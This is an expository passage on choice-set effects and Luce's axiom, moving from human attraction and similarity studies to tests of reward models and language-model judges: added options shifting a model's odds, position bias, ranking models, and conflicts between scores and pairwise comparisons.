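By 2014, dozens of studies had reported attraction effects, and popular books presented them as a fact about shoppers. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, noticed that almost all these studies described every attribute with a number. They ran 19 studies, each with 68 to 681 participants, in which people tasted, saw or read a non-numerical description of at least one attribute. None of the 19 produced an attraction effect. In one, people sampled cherry and grape Kool-Aid, and adding a watered-down grape reduced the share choosing the regular grape from 53% to 39%. The researchers call this reversal a repulsion effect, though it narrowly missed statistical significance.

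They then kept the options the same and changed only how they presented one attribute.

| Choice | Presentation | Target's share without decoy | Target's share with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles, 507 people | Chance of winning as a number | 14% | 28% |
| | Chance of winning as a shaded wheel | 24% | 26% |
| Gambles, 791 people | Chance of winning as a number | 21% | 37% |
| | Chance of winning as a shaded wheel | 34% | 35% |
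| Televisions, 240 people | Picture quality as a rating | 33% | 57% |
| | Picture quality as a photo | 53% | 35% |

The effect was large when numbers were used and absent otherwise. A much larger online version did not reproduce the drop from 53% to 35% and found no effect in either direction for photos.

Frederick and colleagues also failed to reproduce earlier attraction effects with more realistic options, including two of Simonson and Tversky's. They also failed to reproduce one from *Not Just for Consumers* (Trueblood, 2013), in which people picked the largest of several rectangles and showed all three effects. In the same journal issue as Frederick and colleagues' paper, Yang and Lynn reported that only 11 of their 91 attempts to produce an attraction effect had succeeded.

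Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect had always been meant as a test of choice theory, not as a tool for marketers. They said nobody should expect it when people can't see that one option dominates another or already have firm preferences. In *Antecedents of the Attraction Effect*, Mishra, Umesh and Stem (1993) had already traced much of the variation in the effect's size to seven variables, including people's knowledge of the product, their involvement in the task and how similar the decoy seemed to the target.

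Both sides can be right, because they disagree mainly about how common the effect is. Choices between numerical gambles violated regularity in large samples, including the sceptics' own, so no mixture of fixed rankings can describe those choices. The null results give Luce's axiom limited support. An option that almost nobody wants has a strength near zero, so adding it should leave the other shares nearly unchanged, as happened with the shaded wheels. These results don't resolve the red bus problem, because many people want the red bus.

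### Do the effects carry over to people judging text?

None of these experiments asked people to choose between written answers. It is unclear whether anyone has run the direct test, in which some raters see two chatbot responses to a prompt and others see the same two plus a third. Zhang and colleagues name human-AI alignment as an application of their model, but the decoy and compromise effects they cite come from the consumer experiments above.

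One of Frederick and colleagues' replications comes closest to the case of chatbot responses. Participants chose among products that had both a quality score and a verbal description, and the researchers found an attraction effect. The effect disappeared when they removed the score and kept the description. Chatbot responses are like the products in the second version because their accuracy and tone aren't given as numbers, so adding a clumsy third response may do little to make raters favor the better one it resembles. The analogy is loose, because those participants read about a product, whereas raters judge the text itself.

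Some annotation schemes reintroduce numbers by having raters score each response for accuracy or helpfulness before they choose. Evidence on whether scoring first makes people susceptible to decoys is mixed. When people rated the television pictures before choosing, a decoy raised the target's share from 34% to 41%. When people first estimated the gambles' chances from the wheels, it made no difference. Raters who must justify their verdicts may also be more susceptible, as Simonson's students were.

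The similarity effect seems the most likely of the three to carry over, because it doesn't require numbers or a visible flaw. Developers often sample several responses from one model, and some will say the same thing in different words. If raters who like that content have to pick one response, they will split their choices among the similar ones, just as people did between the two buses. A compromise effect is also conceivable for an attribute raters can see at a glance, such as length. Simonson found the effect for products described with numbers, and Trueblood found it when people compared the sizes of rectangles.

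## Adding an option to the choice: evidence from reward models and language-model judges

Adding an option can change an AI system's relative odds of choosing the others only if the system processes that option when it evaluates them. Standard reward models score each response separately, so they satisfy Luce's axiom regardless of the labels they were trained on. Many language-model judges receive all the options in one prompt, so the test is informative for them.

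### Models that score each response alone

Suppose a reward model gives response A a reward of 2 and response B a reward of 1. Under Luce's formula, the odds of A over B are e²/e¹, or about 2.72. Adding response C doesn't change these odds because the rewards for A and B stay the same. A reward model trained on random labels would also satisfy Luce's axiom for this reason, so researchers can test only how well the model fits the labels, including labels from larger choice sets.

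Scoring each option separately also limits which choices a model can get right. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?*, give the example of choosing the median. The median of 2, 5 and 8 is 5, but the median of 2, 5 and 1 is 2. A model that scores each number alone gives 2 and 5 the same scores both times, so it must get at least one answer wrong. Some questions are about how the options compare, so a violation of Luce's axiom is not always an error.

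The guarantee also depends on the scores being fixed. Many language-model judges sample a score, say from 1 to 10, and a developer picks the response with the highest score. If the judge scores each response separately, adding C does not affect the scores of A and B, so regularity holds. But the sampled scores contain independent noise that need not follow the Gumbel distribution, and an earlier section showed that with normal noise, adding a third option can shift the odds between the first two.

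Even when a judge rates one answer at a time, its score can depend on what else it sees. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had six language-model judges rate the same answers with and without the views of other participants in the discussion. Seeing those views changed the ratings, in opposite directions for different judges.

Some training methods deliberately compare responses with each other. The method in *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) ranks all the correct responses to a prompt together and turns the ranks into rewards, so adding a response to the group can change the rewards of the others. When the researchers judged the same groups four times, these rewards had an average variance of 0.016, compared with 0.026 for rewards assigned separately. This is evidence of repeatability, but it doesn't test Luce's axiom, because the groups never changed.

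### How the Jev study measured a shift

The most thorough test of added options used Jev, a commercial model that TypeSafe released in September 2026. For *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, researchers made 299,463 calls to one version of Jev in October 2026. They pre-registered the study, fixing their hypotheses, materials and analysis before taking any measurements.

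Jev had to classify customers' messages into 77 banking topics, general requests into 150 topics, and news stories into four. For each text, the researchers used a preliminary run to find the strongest wrong label, B, to compare with the correct label, A. They then measured the log-odds of A over B with only those two labels available, and again with a third label, C, added. This shows whether Jev's probabilities depend on the list of options, but because every text has a correct label, it doesn't show how Jev would judge responses that differ in quality or taste.

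Jev doesn't give exactly the same probabilities each time, so some shift would appear even if C had no effect. Averaging the absolute sizes of the shifts would not remove this noise, because errors in either direction count as positive. The researchers instead measured every choice set twice. Let D be the true shift, and let s₂² and s₃² be the noise variances for the sets of two and three options. On average,

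(observed shift)² = D² + s₂² + s₃².

The difference n between two measurements of the same set contains noise from both, so n² averages 2s². It follows that

(observed shift)² − (n₂² + n₃²)/2

averages D², even if one set is noisier than the other. The researchers call this quantity the squared excess. They average it over the texts and take the square root, which gives a typical shift, or root mean square (RMS), with the noise removed. For example, if the noise term is 0.16 nats, an uncorrected RMS of 0.26 nats corresponds to a true shift of about 0.20.

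The main analysis used the 647 texts, about a quarter of the total, for which both labels had received at least 5% of the probability. Jev rounds probabilities to whole percentages, which matters for small values because moving B from 5% to 6% changes the log-odds by roughly 0.2 nats. But the results were similar when the researchers kept only texts where B had at least 10%.

### What one more label did to Jev's odds

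The researchers tried five kinds of added label. In the table, a positive average shift means the odds moved towards the correct label. The RMS ranges cover the banking messages and general requests, and the last column covers all the banking messages.

| Added label | RMS shift (nats) | Average shift, new label last | Average shift, new label first | Top choice changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From an unrelated subject | 0.20–0.23 | +0.05 | −0.01 | 5.6% |
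| Random, same subject | 0.20–0.21 | +0.03 | +0.05 | 5.8% |
| Similar to the correct label | 0.26–0.31 | +0.01 | +0.10 | 5.3% |
| Similar to the wrong label | 0.24–0.32 | +0.10 | +0.18 | 5.4% |
| Paraphrase of the wrong label | 0.43–0.52 | +0.36 | +0.57 | 14.7% |

All ten shifts on the two main datasets were statistically significant and between 1.2 and 3 times as large as the noise. Repeating the same call changed the top choice only 1% of the time. Replacing the labels with neutral names such as "Option 37", and moving their text into a description, did not reduce the effect. Accuracy hardly changed with one added label, because the shifts went in both directions and the choice was not close for most texts.

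The most telling result comes from the labels taken from an unrelated subject, which received about 0.1% of the probability on the banking messages. By the previous section's formula, regularity allows a shift of only about 0.01 nats against an option that had 10%. The typical shift was about 20 times larger. This calculation uses averages, and the researchers leave a formal test of regularity to future work. But it strongly suggests that no mixture of orderings can explain Jev's probabilities, because a label with almost no chance of being chosen changed how the other two compared.

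The direction of the shifts was also partly predictable. A label similar to the wrong answer took probability mainly from the wrong answer, as in the similarity effect. The attraction effect would have moved the odds the other way, and the data rule out an average shift in that direction. However, this doesn't test the decoys used on shoppers, because a similar topic label is not a visibly worse version of the label it resembles.

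### Adding a paraphrase

The paraphrase corresponds to the red bus, and Luce's axiom and Tversky's elimination by aspects predict different effects from adding it. If it is a perfect clone of B, then under Luce's axiom the odds of A over B stay the same, so the odds of A over the two versions of B together are halved, a log-odds shift of −ln 2, or −0.69 nats. Under elimination by aspects, A keeps its share and the two versions of B split the rest, so the odds of A over B double, a shift of +0.69 nats, and the odds of A over the pair stay the same.

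| | Correct label | Wrong label | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev before the addition | 65.6% | 34.4% | – |
| Luce's axiom predicts | 49% | 26% | 26% |
| Elimination by aspects predicts | 66% | 17% | 17% |
| Jev after the addition | 64.0% | 23.6% | 12.4% |

Jev's correct label kept nearly all its probability, which fits elimination by aspects. But the paraphrase received only about a third of the two wrong labels' combined probability, instead of the predicted half. The log-odds of A over B rose by 0.37 nats, about 53% of the predicted 0.69, and the log-odds of A over both wrong labels fell by 0.11. Under the pre-registered rules, the result is intermediate and matches neither theory.

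The result doesn't rule out elimination by aspects in general, because a paraphrase need not be a perfect clone. Suppose the correct label's aspects have a total weight of 66, and the original wrong label and its paraphrase share aspects with a weight of 30. The original also has aspects of its own with a weight of 5, and the paraphrase has its own with a weight of 2.5. The theory then predicts shares of 64%, 24% and 12%, very close to Jev's. But the theory can't explain the effect of the unrelated labels, because it always satisfies regularity.

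### Longer lists and separate questions

The researchers next expanded the list from two options to as many as 255. Some lists contained unrelated labels, and others used labels from the same subject until those ran out.

| Number of options | 4 | 16 | 64 | 255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMS shift, unrelated labels | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 1.02 |
| RMS shift, related labels first | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
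| Accuracy, unrelated labels | 85.2% | 85.2% | 84.0% | 81.4% |
| Accuracy, related labels first | 85.5% | 85.6% | 85.9% | 83.9% |

The squared shift grew by 0.134 on average each time the number of options doubled, with no sign of levelling off. A typical shift of 1 nat can move a probability of 70% down to 46% or up to 86%, so a company that automatically accepts answers above 70% would need a new threshold whenever its list of labels changed.

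Even adding 128 unrelated questions to the same call changed the average probability of A by less than 0.0006. The dependence therefore appears to come from processing a question's options together, although the researchers inferred this from Jev's outputs without examining its internals.

They also tried to remedy this by asking a separate yes/no question about each label. This nearly eliminated the dependence, since added labels changed the log ratio of two "yes" probabilities by no more than 0.02 nats. But choosing the label with the highest "yes" probability was 8.7 percentage points less accurate than showing Jev the whole list. With 128 options, accuracy was 69.3%, compared with 84.9% for the whole list.

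Scoring options separately doesn't always reduce accuracy so much. Li and colleagues trained small models to select tools, web page elements and other actions. Some models scored each option alone, and others took the whole list as input. On one set of choices, the best separate scorer was right 62.6% of the time, against 41.6% for the best model given the whole list. On choosing between tools and functions, separate scorers were less than three percentage points behind. They did much worse, at 60.9% against 75.9%, on determining whether the available functions could handle a request.

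#### Two comparison models

The Jev researchers ran the added-option test on two other models, Kev-4B and Qwen3.5-4B-Base. Kev-4B scores each option alone and converts the scores into probabilities. The researchers gave Qwen3.5-4B-Base a prompt listing all the options and took the probability it assigned to each label's text. The accuracies in the table are lower than those above because they cover only closely contested texts.

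| | RMS shift from one added option | Paraphrase: log-odds of A over B | Paraphrase: log-odds of A over both wrong labels | Accuracy with 2 options | Accuracy with 255, mostly unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luce's axiom, perfect clone | 0 | 0 | −0.69 | – | – |
| Kev-4B | 0.01–0.03 | +0.01 | −0.56 | 74.7% | 57.8% |
| Jev | 0.20–0.52 | +0.37 | −0.11 | 72.9% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B-Base | 0.70–1.10 | −0.01 | −0.43 | 54.9% | 49.7% |

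Kev-4B behaves as expected for a model that scores each option separately. Its combined shift is −0.56 rather than −0.69, probably because it scored the paraphrases slightly lower than the originals. A paraphrase with three-quarters of the original's strength would produce a shift of −0.56 and still satisfy Luce's axiom.

Qwen's typical shift was the largest of all, but its average shift was only −0.01 because shifts in opposite directions cancelled out. A test that reported only the average would have missed these shifts.

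Kev-4B also lost the most accuracy as the list grew. A longer list gives the model more chances to score a wrong label above the right one. The researchers instead attribute the loss to each wrong option taking its own share of the probability, but that can't be the cause, because sharing out probability doesn't change which option has the highest score.

### Twelve models choosing portfolios

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested choices that have no correct answer. They asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. A typical choice was between a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10% and a 12% return with a standard deviation of 20%. The models had to answer immediately with a single letter.

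To test Luce's axiom, the researchers added a third portfolio that was strictly worse than both of the others, with a lower return and a higher risk. If D is the resulting log-odds shift between the original two, their index is

I = 2/(1 + e^|D|).

The index equals 1 when the odds don't change and approaches 0 as the shift grows. Solving for the shift gives |D| = ln(2/I − 1), so a score of 0.5 corresponds to 1.10 nats. The table applies this formula to each model's average score. Because the index falls less steeply at larger shifts, the conversion tends to understate a model's average shift.

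The transitivity score is the share of three-portfolio chains in which the model's third choice matched the order implied by the first two. The logit scale is the change in log-odds, in nats, for each extra percentage point of expected return, with risk held roughly constant.

| Model | Transitivity | Index | Shift (nats) | Logit scale | Shift ÷ scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.968 | 0.122 | 2.73 | 1.482 | 1.8 |
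| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.301 | 1.73 | 0.381 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.983 | 0.322 | 1.65 | 0.632 | 2.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.986 | 0.327 | 1.63 | 0.249 | 6.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.498 | 1.10 | 0.393 | 2.8 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.503 | 1.09 | 0.284 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.586 | 0.88 | 0.488 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.957 | 0.644 | 0.74 | 0.311 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.000 | 0.763 | 0.48 | 0.162 | 3.0 |
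| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.987 | 0.802 | 0.40 | 1.044 | 0.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.994 | 0.824 | 0.36 | 0.098 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.920 | 0.16 | 0.039 | 4.1 |

No model's scores satisfied Luce's axiom, although most models ranked the portfolios almost perfectly consistently. GPT-4o's choices formed no cycles, but its index was the second lowest of the twelve. Consistent ranking is therefore weak evidence that the odds are stable. All twelve models are older and weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

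The scores for the Claude and GPT models partly reflect sampling error. The researchers could not read these models' probabilities, so they estimated the odds from repeated answers, 50 for each three-option menu. If two portfolios are equally popular, comparing 50 answers with another 50 produces an apparent shift of about 0.3 nats on average, even if the axiom holds. These errors don't cancel because the index uses the absolute value of the shift, and unlike the squared excess, the index is not corrected for them.

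#### What the index measures

A model can score low because its log-odds are very sensitive to differences in value, even if its preferences are not unusually unstable. A five-point difference in return changes Gemma 4's log-odds by about 7.4 nats and Llama 3.1 8B's by about 0.2. A disturbance of the same size to the value each model assigns to a portfolio therefore changes Gemma 4's log-odds much more.

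Dividing the shift by the logit scale expresses it in percentage points of expected return. This reverses the order of the two models, with a shift of 1.8 points for Gemma 4 and 4.1 for Llama. The calculation is rough because it uses averages, and it assumes that the same scale applies when a third option is present. Both models still violate Luce's axiom, which requires a shift of zero on any scale. But the reversal means that the index can't be used to rank models by how strongly an extra option disturbs their preferences.

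Buchanan and Foster also trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B to have the same attitude to risk but logit scales of 1, 2 and 4, which helps to test the index. The index fell from 0.948 to 0.857 and then 0.496, which correspond to shifts of 0.10, 0.29 and 1.11 nats. If only the scale had mattered, the shifts would have been 0.10, 0.21 and 0.41. So the scale explains part of the fall, but the copies with larger scales were also more sensitive relative to the strength of their own preferences.

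A given shift in log-odds changes the probability more when the choice is close. If Gemma 4's log-odds of choosing its preferred portfolio fall from 7.4 to 4.7, the probability drops only from 99.9% to 99.1%. The same shift would reduce a 50% probability to 6%.

Training can reduce the problem. An earlier copy of Llama, trained only to match the target preferences, had an index of 0.355. Buchanan and Foster then added penalties for several kinds of inconsistency, including any change in the odds when a dominated portfolio was added. The copy with a scale of 1 reached 0.948. A model that reads all the options together can come close to satisfying the axiom, at least on the kind of choice it was trained for.

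### Separating position bias from dependence on the choice set

Adding an option usually moves the others to new places in the list, so position bias can look like a violation of Luce's axiom. Suppose a judge assigns A and B equal utility but adds 1 to the log-utility of the first option, 0.2 to the second and 0 to the third. With A before B, the log-odds of A over B are 0.8. Adding C at the top moves A and B to second and third place, where the log-odds are 0.2. This shift of −0.6 nats does not depend on what C is.

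As with pairwise comparisons, averaging the log-odds over both orders of A and B corrects for this. In the example, the average is zero both with and without C. Both the Jev study and Buchanan and Foster balanced the order this way, so a constant advantage for one position can't explain their results. Balancing works less well if the advantage varies with the options. In the Jev study, even after averaging over the order of A and B, a label similar to the wrong answer shifted the log-odds by 0.18 nats when listed first and 0.10 when listed last.

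Position bias can be far larger than the effect being measured. When Buchanan and Foster showed models two identical portfolios, Qwen 3 14B chose between them with log-odds of more than 7 nats. They report that models with strong position bias also tended to have the largest violations of Luce's axiom, but the correlation in their scores is only about 0.24 across the twelve models. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had extreme position bias but one of the smaller violations, and Gemma 2 9B had little position bias but one of the larger ones.

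Position bias is also common when language models judge responses. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that judges from four model families reversed their verdict on 55.4% of pairs when the order of the responses was swapped. Random inconsistency can't explain this, because a judge that flipped a coin each time would reverse itself on only half of the pairs.

A response's label can affect a model's preference, as can its position. In *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, Agrawal and Mamidi (2026) separated the two effects by presenting each pair in four ways, with the positions swapped, the letters swapped, both or neither. Jev's probability for a summary was 6.1 percentage points lower when that summary came first. Clef Flash, a rival model, showed no position effect on summaries but favoured the one labelled B by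 8.2 points, and on jokes it favoured A by 8.6. Near an even split, Jev's 6.1-point shift equals about 0.24 nats, which is as large as many of the shifts from adding a label. Yet Jev had almost no average preference for the first option on the classification texts, so researchers need to measure position bias on the task they are studying.

Another approach is to estimate the bias as part of the model. *OSCAR* (2026) adds a separate position term for each judge to the Bradley-Terry log-odds, along with terms for length and model family. This works only if the dataset records which response appeared first as well as which one the judge chose.

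### Judges comparing written responses

An appendix to *Pairwise or Pointwise?* reports the closest test on the kind of responses used in reward training. Llama 3 judges ranked responses to prompts from UltraFeedback, and the researchers counted how often the order of responses A and B reversed when the third response was D instead of C.

| Judge | Reversals, A and B listed first | Reversals, C or D listed first |
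|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.5% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.1% | 13.5% |

Replacing C with D changes neither the positions of A and B nor the number of options, so these can't have caused the reversals. As with Jev, the changing option had a larger effect when it came first. The reversal rates are hard to convert into log-odds because a shift of 0.5 nats reverses the order only if the judge started within 0.5 nats of indifference, so the count leaves out shifts on clear-cut pairs. The appendix also gives no reversal rate for identical sets judged twice, so it is unclear how much of the effect was noise.

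Keeping the rest of the prompt the same also helps because wording alone can shift the odds between two options. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, offered twelve models a standard and a premium product. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium one if the prompt presented the purchase as a treat or an upgrade instead of a practical necessity. Even neutral text can have an effect. When Agrawal and Mamidi added headings stating that the source of each summary was "Not provided", Jev's probability for the first summary fell by 4.7 points. Adding a third option makes the prompt longer, so part of any shift may come from the extra text instead of the option's merits.

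Agrawal and Mamidi also added an option to a comparison of two chatbot responses, letting Jev answer that neither was better. Jev never chose this answer in 53 cases where people's overall verdict was neutral. But across all the comparisons, just listing the option last changed how Jev divided its probability between the two responses.

Other studies have tested language models on more artificial choices. In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose between job candidates. Adding a candidate who was clearly worse than one of the original candidates generally made the models more likely to choose that original candidate, which is the attraction effect. The candidates' qualifications were numbers, as in most experiments that found the effect in people. In *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*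 (2024), models ranked the answers to questions with a known solution. Removing the correct answer significantly changed the order of the remaining answers, and removing a wrong one had a smaller but noticeable effect.

No published study appears to have measured how much the log-odds between two chatbot responses shift when a third is added, with noise and position bias removed. The researchers who tested Jev suggest preference tasks as a next step. Their main experiment cost $6.79, so cost is unlikely to be the obstacle.

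## Rankings of lists, and whether scores, pairs and rankings agree

The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices from a shrinking set of options. Ranked lists can therefore show, without a second group of judges, whether the odds of choosing one option over another stay the same as other options drop out.

### The probability of a ranking

Suppose responses A, B and C have strengths 4, 2 and 1. The probability of the ranking A, B, C is then

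P(ABC) = v(A)/[v(A) + v(B) + v(C)] × v(B)/[v(B) + v(C)] = 4/7 × 2/3 = 38.1%.

The last response takes the remaining place, so a list of K responses involves K − 1 choices.

| Ranking | First choice | Second choice | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 4/7 | 2/3 | 38.1% |
| ACB | 4/7 | 1/3 | 19.0% |
| BAC | 2/7 | 4/5 | 22.9% |
| BCA | 2/7 | 1/5 | 5.7% |
| CAB | 1/7 | 4/6 | 9.5% |
| CBA | 1/7 | 2/6 | 4.8% |

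A is above B in ABC, ACB and CAB, whose probabilities add up to two-thirds. The Bradley-Terry model gives the same figure, 4/(4 + 2). Fang and colleagues note that the Bradley-Terry model can always be derived from Plackett-Luce in this way. A and B both stay in the list with their strengths unchanged until the judge picks one of them, so the odds of picking A before B are 4 to 2 however many other items are picked first.

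### Do later places match the first places?

With these strengths, A should come first in 57.1% of lists, B in 28.6% and C in 14.3%. The same strengths should also account for second places. When A comes first, B should take second place twice as often as C, and when B comes first, A should take second place four times as often as C.

This comparison can reveal violations that pairs miss. In the earlier example, people choose between "dog", "cat" and "feline", and half of them prefer dogs. If they rank the three messages, "dog" comes first in half of the lists and "cat" and "feline" in a quarter each, so the first places give "dog" twice the strength of "feline". Under the axiom, "dog" should then come second in two-thirds of the lists that start with "cat". But "feline" always comes second in those lists, because everyone who put "cat" first prefers cats. The pairs all split evenly, so they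 would not reveal this violation.

Later places can also fail to match the strengths implied by first places because judges stop paying attention. Suppose a judge chooses the winner from A, B and C with probabilities proportional to their strengths of 4, 2 and 1, but orders the other two by coin toss. B then finishes above C in 57.1% of lists instead of 66.7%, and the log-odds fall from 0.69 to 0.29 nats. A developer who extracts pairs from these lists would underestimate the gap between B and C, although the first places show it correctly.

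Finding that the same scale fits each place in a ranking is weaker evidence for Luce's axiom than it may seem, because the winner usually stays on the screen while the judge orders the rest. The second choice therefore isn't quite a choice from a smaller set. If option C makes option A look better than it would without C, it could do so at every stage of the ranking.

### Do pairs in a list match pairs shown separately?

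A researcher can check for such effects by showing A and B on their own and comparing how often A wins with how often it finishes above B in the lists. If every judge has a fixed ranking, the two rates should match, even if the judges' rankings differ. A clear mismatch therefore means that the rest of the list, or the task of ranking, changed how some judges compared the two responses. This rules out any mixture of fixed rankings, including those that satisfy Luce's axiom.

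*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports an experiment close to this test. GPT-4o ranked seven responses to each of 1,000 prompts from Nectar, a preference dataset. The researchers used GPT-4o's own separate comparisons as the correct order for each pair, so the reported "accuracy" measures GPT-4o's agreement with itself. When GPT-4o wrote the list directly, 86.1% of the pairs matched its separate comparisons. When it first wrote out all 21 comparisons in the same prompt, 82.2% of the pairs in the final list matched.

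It is hard to say how much of the 14% mismatch came from the list. The researchers don't report how often GPT-4o's separate comparisons would change if repeated, and direct lists had the strongest position bias. The figures also cover only which response won each pair, not the odds. But direct lists were also the more accurate kind on two other datasets with independent labels, by 3 points on one and 7.5 on the other.

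### Ranking from the worst up

A judge could also build a list from the bottom, choosing the worst response first. To keep the pairwise rates the same, the strengths for choosing the worst must be the reciprocals of the original ones, 1/4 for A, 1/2 for B and 1 for C. The judge then picks B as the worse of A and B with probability (1/2)/(1/4 + 1/2), or two-thirds, as before. But the two procedures give different probabilities for which response comes last.

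| How the judge builds the list | A last | B last | C last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best first, strengths 4, 2 and 1 | 10.5% | 28.6% | 61.0% |
| Worst first, strengths 1/4, 1/2 and 1 | 14.3% | 28.6% | 57.1% |

This is the result that surprised Luce, which an earlier section explained by the lopsided shape of Gumbel noise. It also has a short proof. Consider only the lists that put C last. If the judge chooses the best first, the odds of ABC over BAC are

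[v(A) + v(C)] / [v(B) + v(C)] = 5/3.

A judge who starts with the worst has already placed C and chooses between A and B alone, so the odds are v(A)/v(B), or 2. The two expressions are equal only if A and B have the same strength. The same argument for the other pairs shows that all the strengths must be equal.

A mismatch between last-place frequencies and inverted strengths therefore doesn't show that the judge is confused. Someone who forms one noisy impression of each response and sorts the impressions produces the same list whether they start from the best or the worst. With Gumbel noise, C comes last 61.0% of the time either way. Estimating strengths from the last-place frequencies would make A 5.8 times as strong as C, when it is actually four times as strong.

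To test whether the direction of ranking matters, a researcher can ask some judges to rank responses from best to worst and others from worst to best, then compare how often each full ranking occurs. A difference would show that the instructions changed the judgements. If the frequencies match and the strengths are unequal, Luce's axiom can hold for choosing the best or for choosing the worst, but not for both. Distinguishing 61.0% from 57.1% takes thousands of lists.

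### What a list hides

A single ranking cannot contain a cycle, so ranking lists can hide cyclic preferences. In the earlier example, the cyclic rates of 0.8 sum to 2.4, which breaks the triangle inequality. A judge with these preferences who has to rank all three responses might produce ABC, BCA and CAB equally often, which reduces each rate to two-thirds and the sum to 2. Pairs extracted from lists always satisfy the triangle inequality, so passing that test gives no information about the judge.

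A ranking of K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, or 36 for nine responses. These comparisons are not independent, because if A is ranked above B and B above C, A must be above C.

Suppose a judge orders K equally good responses at random. The number of others a given response beats is equally likely to be anything from 0 to K − 1, so its variance is (K² − 1)/12. If the K − 1 comparisons were independent coin tosses, the variance would be (K − 1)/4. The true variance is (K + 1)/3 times as large, or 1.7 times for four responses and 3.3 times for nine. With nine responses, treating the pairs as independent would make the confidence interval for a response's win rate little more than half as wide as it should be.

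### How training uses lists

OpenAI's annotators for InstructGPT ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. The developers split each ranking into all its pairs and fitted the Bradley-Terry model to them. They kept the pairs from each prompt in the same training step, because the reward model overfitted when they shuffled the pairs as if they were separate judgements. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) followed the same practice.

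Listwise preference optimisation trains on the whole ranking. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) starts from the Plackett-Luce loss, which is minus the logarithm of the ranking's probability. For the ranking ABC, with strengths 4, 2 and 1, the loss is ln(7/4) + ln(3/2), or about 0.97. For lists of two, the method is identical to direct preference optimisation.

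Given enough data, pairs and whole lists lead to the same strengths if Luce's axiom holds, but can lead to different ones if it fails. For example, the earlier judges divide evenly between ABC and CBA, so every pair ties and the Bradley-Terry model gives all three responses the same reward. The best-fitting Plackett-Luce model instead gives B a strength √2 times that of the others, a lead of 0.35 nats, even though B never comes first. B gains because, once the first response is chosen, it is always picked over the only other one left.

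Wu and colleagues address unreliable rankings, which may result from inconsistent annotators, near-ties or errors in a reward model. Their training loss gives some weight to the least probable ranking under the current scores. They prove that this ranking always runs from lowest score to highest, so sorting the list finds it without checking every possible order. In some of their experiments, a reward model ranked the lists, so those rankings provide no evidence about whether human preferences fit a single scale.

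### Scores against comparisons

Turning the same data into scores, pairs or lists often makes little difference to the result. Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, applied 72 ranking methods to the results of 20 models on four mathematics tests. On each test, between 19 and 34 of the methods gave exactly the same order as average accuracy, and most of the others came close. But those methods all used the same set of right and wrong answers. Agreement is much lower when researchers ask a judge for new judgements in a different format.

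Rounding alone can make a judge's scores disagree with its pairwise choices, even when both come from a single utility scale. If two responses are worth 3.6 and 4.4 to a judge, both get a 4 on a five-point scale, but the judge will usually prefer the second in a direct comparison.

Finer scoring scales reduce ties, but by less than the number of possible scores suggests. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, had three language models use five formats to judge 15,406 responses. Two or more responses tied for the top score on 77–78% of prompts when the judges could only accept or reject, and on 40–47% when they scored from 0 to 100. The judges mostly used multiples of five, and the 101 possible scores distinguished responses about as well as 7 to 12 equally used ones would.

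GPT-5 often preferred one of two responses that it had scored equally. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had it judge 7,000 pairs of responses, both by scoring each response separately and by comparing the two directly. The separate scores tied on 59.8% of the pairs, but GPT-5 called a tie in only 3.9% of the direct comparisons. On the 3,662 pairs where GPT-5's scores tied but the benchmark's reference scores differed, its direct comparisons chose a winner 97.9% of the time and agreed with the reference 78.5% of the time.

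#### How often do the formats conflict?

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, measured conflicts between five-point scores and comparisons on about 10,800 pairs. They had the judge make each comparison in both orders and recorded a tie if the verdicts differed. They also tested a remedy in which the judge scores on a 100-point scale and the researchers average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each.

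| Judge | Conflicts with five-point scores | Conflicts with averaged 100-point scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.7% | 29.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | 23.8% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 22.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.3% | 14.9% |

The paper introduces the problem as lower-scored responses winning comparisons, but it also counts a tie in only one format as a conflict, so its rates are upper limits on true reversals. The remedy removed more than a third of the 70B model's conflicts without changing the model, so at least that many came from how the researchers extracted the score. The rates also vary with the question. The 70B model's average rate was 52.2% when the judges assessed factuality, coherence and helpfulness separately on another set of responses.

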